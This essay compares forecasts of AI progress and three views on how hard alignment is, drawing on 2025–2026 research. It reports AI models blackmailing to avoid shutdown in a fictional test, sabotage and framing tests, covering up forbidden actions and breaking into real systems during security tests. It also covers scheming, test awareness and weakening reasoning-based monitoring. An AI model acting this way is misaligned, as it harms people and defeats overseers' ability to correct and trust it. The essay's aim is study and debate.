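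But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a reader can consistently believe their case for slow economic change without believing their case about safety, because the first rests on how long firms take to reorganize and the second rests largely on other arguments. Thompson, for example, accepts their account of work but thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. They prefer strengthening society's defenses to restricting AI companies, because restrictions burden people who have done no harm and rivals can match the leading models within months.

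Kokotajlo's team also allows for an in-between period. According to a footnote in the joint essay, they expect AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives. One reader of the essay asked about a scenario where AI does 60–70% of research tasks while people still supply the new ideas. Research would then speed up without runaway acceleration, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already be in a similar position.

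A person can also be unsure which account is right. Strong AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 under Kokotajlo's account and a 5% chance under Narayanan and Kapoor's. If someone gives the first account a 30% chance of being right and the second a 70% chance, her overall estimate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 25%. This estimate reflects her uncertainty about which account is right, not belief in a mixture of the two, and she has good reason to prepare for both futures.

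### The promised metrics

The joint essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would give an early indication of which future the world was heading for. As of December 2026, the two sides don't seem to have published any together, though each has worked on its own measurements.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, introduced a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). The paper has no authors from the *AI 2027* team. The project gives AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world, and researchers study a few attempts closely instead of scoring thousands automatically. In the first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's store. It did so with two errors, one of which a person had to fix. Narayanan reports that agents in later work on open-ended research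 showed weaknesses in creativity and judgment, though he thinks developers may overcome these soon.

Kokotajlo's team tracks how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. These measurements are more informative about what happens inside the companies, while CRUX is closer to the practical difficulties that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. Neither directly measures the link between faster research and change in the rest of the economy, which is what the two sides disagree about.

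A conditional forecast could show whether the two sides expect different things. Both could estimate what share of American office work AI will do without supervision two years after a company has sustained a fivefold research speedup for a year. Kokotajlo's team should give a much higher number than Narayanan and Kapoor. If METR is right about Anthropic, the condition may be met soon.

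## Do opposing views on how hard alignment is predict different observations?

If AI speeds up its own development as much as Kokotajlo's team expects, companies may soon have to align systems far more capable than any person. People hold roughly three views on how hard that will be. Experiments and accidents from 2025 and 2026 count slightly against each view, but they don't strongly favor any of them, because hardly anyone gave a date or probability for their predictions about current AI models.

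### Three views

Yudkowsky set out the pessimistic view in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, which MIRI publishes on its website. He argues that developers can safely train an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone. Its good behavior then has to carry over, on the first try, to a stage where it could, because nobody would survive a failure. He thinks abilities will carry over better than good goals, because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to bad predictions but can't correct a goal that only goes wrong in situations that haven't come up yet. His main example is contraception, which people invented once they were clever enough, even though natural selection had shaped them to reproduce. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years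 in the future.

On the incremental view, problems appear early and developers fix them as they go. Barnett and colleagues point out that cars and planes became safer this way, and that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without any single breakthrough. Jan Leike, then co-leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, described a more ambitious version in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The plan was to train an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence, with a target date of mid-2027.

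The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think developers can control AI quite easily, and they put the risk of extinction at 1%, according to a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope also won a $50,000 prize in 2023 for an essay against the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI will abandon human values as it suddenly becomes much more capable.

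Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a common reason to expect scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while planning to seize power. People who expect scheming for this reason argue that an AI could scheme to get almost anything, from paperclips to prime numbers, while an honest AI has to want something harmless. They conclude that there are more possible schemers than honest AIs, so training will probably produce a schemer.

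A counting argument fails unless training is about equally likely to produce each possibility. Of the rules that fit a thousand labeled photographs of cats, far more get the next photograph wrong than right, yet trained networks usually recognize the next cat. But a pessimist can reply that a schemer would pass its developers' tests just as an honest AI would, so the tests can't favor the honest one. Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to expect honesty.

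The table shows what people on each side wrote about three claims that experiments can at least partly test.

| Claim | Pessimists | Incrementalists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained values carry over to new situations | Not as far as abilities do, once abilities "start to generalize far" (2022) | Not always, but developers can fix the gaps they find (2025) | Yes, because training shapes values reliably (2023) |
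| AI systems deceive people or seek power without being told to | Yes, but deceiving programmers is a problem of the superintelligent level (2022) | The likely dangers are ones already visible in today's systems, such as cheating on tasks (2025) | The usual argument for expecting it fails (2024) |
| Alignment research keeps up with AI's abilities | No, the field "is not making real progress" (2022) | Yes, with help from an automated researcher by mid-2027 (2023) | Yes, because it is easier to experiment on AIs than on people (2023) |

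Leike's target is the only entry with a deadline, and it was a goal rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky stated the order in which problems would appear but gave no dates or probabilities. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025, so they can get credit for predicting the events of 2026 but not those of the previous three years.

### Three meanings of "aligned"

Some of the argument is verbal, and Chalmers' subscripts help here too. People call an AI system aligned in at least three senses:

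- **Aligned-1**: it behaves well in ordinary use today.
- **Aligned-2**: it still behaves well under pressure, for example when testers tempt it or a user tries to trick it.
- **Aligned-3**: it would remain safe however capable it became.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He says that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would, he would probably pick Claude's. He is still very worried about future models. These views are consistent because he is praising today's models in roughly the first sense and worrying about the third.

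Yudkowsky's standard is low in one way, since he writes that the makers of a powerful AI have solved alignment if it leaves any survivors. A chatbot can neither meet nor fail this standard, however polite or rude it is, because it couldn't kill everyone if it tried. The progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 that Barnett and colleagues cite is progress in aligned-1, and Yudkowsky could accept all of it.

The two sides would still disagree if they stopped using the word, because they differ over how much good behavior today, or under pressure, raises the chance that a far more capable system will be safe. They differ less about current methods. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by Leike and his colleague Ilya Sutskever that OpenAI's techniques at the time would not work on superintelligence. Leike and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone would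 find better techniques in time.

### Do trained values carry over?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Some of Anthropic's Claude models had blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down, and the researchers wanted to know what kind of training would stop this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Then they trained copies of it on different examples.

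| Extra training | Amount | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations very like those in the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

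In the last row, the AI advises someone else and never has to resist temptation itself, yet the training carried over to tests in which the model acted alone. That model also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training directly on temptations similar to those in the tests lowered the scores on those tests but did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later training by trial and error.

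This result supports the view that developers can teach values that carry over. But it depended heavily on small details. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to better fit its constitution, misbehavior went back up to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods will work on more capable models.

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher gave a gloomier account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if the best methods generalize well and many others don't.

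An optimist who thinks training shapes values reliably should have expected training on some 10,000 examples of resisting temptation to achieve more than a drop from 22% to 15%. An incrementalist should have expected the obvious fix to fail and a better one to work, which is roughly what happened. Yudkowsky's 2022 list is compatible with either result, since none of these models was dangerous enough for his claim to apply. So the experiments modestly favor the incremental view over the optimistic one, and provide almost no evidence about the pessimistic one.

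Both sides can also explain the studies of "emergent misalignment" in a way that fits their view. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these studies, in which researchers trained models on a narrow set of examples, such as insecure computer code, and the models became misaligned much more broadly. A pessimist can say that developers trained for one thing and got something much worse, while an optimist can say that a model seems to learn good and bad character as a whole, so the effects of good examples should spread just as widely, as those of the ethical advice did. Neither explanation is much evidence for the view behind it, because both sides came up with their explanations afterwards, and none of the advance statements in the table implied that insecure code would have this effect.

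A perfect test score can be ambiguous too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Anthropic might have made the model much safer, or the model might have recognized that it was being tested, so researchers altered its internal workings to make it less aware of tests. Kutasov and colleagues later gave another explanation for at least part of the improvement, which is that Sonnet 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitations of the blackmail test. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the next models did.

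### Do AI systems deceive or seek power without being told to?

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that some dangers would stay hidden in weak systems. As an example, he said an AI might change its outward behavior to look more aligned and deceive its programmers, a problem that "will appear at the superintelligent level". Yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have already tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and none of them is superintelligent.

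This counts only somewhat against Yudkowsky's claim about timing, because hiding one forbidden action is far from a lasting plan to look trustworthy, and he could say he meant the plan. He also guessed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after this kind of deception did. If deception has arrived early, developers have more time to study it, as incrementalists hoped, but by his guess about half the problems are still to come.

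The blackmail test is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. Researchers built the scenario to tempt the model, so the 22% rate doesn't measure how often a model would do anything similar in a real office.

Yudkowsky and Soares count the blackmail, like Grok's "MechaHitler" outburst, as a sign of "alien drives", while Barnett and colleagues again see human ones. Later experiments fit an explanation based on human writing better than one based on alien drives. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had left a gap, so the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, and better stories reduced the blackmail.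 A pessimist can still say that, whatever the reason, Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant and got one that sometimes blackmailed people.

Real incidents are harder to dismiss as staged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup error had given the models internet access. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

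The models were trying to finish their assigned tasks and showed no sign of seeking power for their own purposes. This looks a lot like the cheating on tasks that Barnett and colleagues had named ten months earlier as a plausible source of danger, so they deserve some credit. The behavior makes "easy to control" sound too strong, but it isn't a counterexample to Belrose and Pope's argument about scheming. Pessimists can point to Yudkowsky's warning that problems may return after a first fix, but they hadn't said that reckless behavior would come before scheming. Optimists would have had much more to explain if the four cases had involved a secret plan to escape.

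### Does alignment research keep pace?

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would produce mostly noise, because the field had no way to recognize real progress. A year later, Leike proposed automating AI safety research. OpenAI dissolved his team in 2024, and he moved to Anthropic, where others have been working on much the same idea.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) discusses how alignment can keep up now that AI models help to build their successors. It introduces a study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The agents did better than human researchers on this problem, which resembles the one people face when they have to supervise an AI smarter than they are.

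*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and cheating on tasks. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, saw the scores on several tests and started again. The agents weren't allowed to copy behavior from a stronger model or make the target model noticeably worse at other things.

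The agents' top-scoring methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans.

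The contest favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and have since changed the paper's title, dropping "reliably" and limiting the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

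All ten failures came with tests, so the agents could tell when they were improving. Yudkowsky complained that nobody can recognize progress on the problems that matter most, and those problems may have no tests. Chen and colleagues say that automated research is riskier where flawed human judgment might let its errors through. The result is good evidence against the idea that more effort produces just noise, but only for problems where progress can be measured well.

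There is also evidence that oversight is falling behind. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly.

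It is too early to judge Leike's plan. AI agents now do some alignment research well, as he hoped, but nobody has shown how to align superintelligence, and about seven months remain before the plan's deadline. Several methods could also fail together. According to *Returning to ARC*, people who are optimistic about monitoring and control usually still expect these methods to break down once humans can't recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen.

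### Can pessimists predict only the endpoint?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares separate easy calls about the future from hard ones. They think it is hard to predict how a particular chatbot will behave next year, but easy to predict that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their reason is that engineers can test their ideas only "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and the ideas must still work "after", when it would win any conflict.

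Barnett and colleagues call this kind of claim unfalsifiable. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict that systems as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, then said afterwards that their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues also doubt the analogy between training and natural selection. Evolution could shape people's motives only through their genes, which hold very little of what a person learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest. The child will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

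Pessimists can reply that a claim can be hard to test in advance and still be true. If a failure would kill everyone, no one could collect the evidence that Barnett and colleagues want. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that friendly behavior is weak evidence, because developers train chatbots to sound friendly whatever is going on inside them.

But the averaging rule means Yudkowsky and Soares can't cite the blackmail as support and ignore good behavior. One can still be stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a model passes a safety test 99% of the time if alignment is easy and 95% of the time if it is hard. A pass favors "easy" by only 1.04 to 1, while a failure favors "hard" by 5 to 1, so it takes about 39 independent passes to balance one failure. A pessimist can therefore reasonably react much more to an incident than to an ordinary day without one. But over millions of ordinary days,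 good behavior should add up to some evidence for "easy", unless the pessimist thinks it is equally likely either way, which he should say before the next test.

The incremental view has a similar weakness. Someone who says that developers will notice problems and fix them can count every incident as a problem noticed. To make this view testable, they have to say how many problems should remain after a given time, or how serious an incident would have to be to show that fixes aren't keeping up.

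### Questions to ask now

A good question should involve a step towards more capable systems, since pessimists expect alignment to fail there. Such a question won't interest everyone, because in the 2023 study of concerned experts and sceptics, questions about alignment research changed only the concerned group's views. But it could separate people who agree that alignment matters but disagree about how hard it is. The probabilities below are guesses at what each side might say.

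**Does the same training work less well on a more capable model?** Before the end of 2027, a developer could give the same alignment training to two models, one far more capable than the other. Outside testers would then write 200 new scenarios that tempt the models to misbehave, and check whether either model recognized them as tests. An optimist might put the chance that the more capable model misbehaves at least twice as often at 10%, and a pessimist might put it at 50%. That result would favor the pessimist by 5 to 1, and its absence would favor the optimist by 1.8 to 1. If the pessimist also says 10%, because both models are still too weak, the experiment can't distinguish the two views.

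**Do fixed problems come back?** Yudkowsky wrote that problems may recur in more capable systems after a first patch. To test this, a developer could apply the best fixes for Chen and colleagues' ten failures to a leading model, then use the same fixes, and no new ones, on its next two successors. Each side would predict how many of the ten failures will have returned by the end of 2028 to at least half their original rate in situations unlike the ones used to fix them. An incrementalist might expect one or two and a pessimist five or more. A second version of the question could allow new fixes, since incrementalists expect developers to keep fixing things.

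**Will a model scheme for a goal that nobody gave it?** The answer would count as yes if investigators showed, using a leading model's internal activity as well as its words, that it behaved well in training in order to protect such a goal. Belrose and Pope might give this a 3% chance by the end of 2028, and someone who accepts the counting argument might give it 40%. A yes would then favor the counting argument's supporter by about 13 to 1, and a no would favor Belrose and Pope by about 1.6 to 1. In a smaller test that could start sooner, the two sides could forecast whether scheming becomes more common during training when nothing in the instructions encourages it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more or less common during training.
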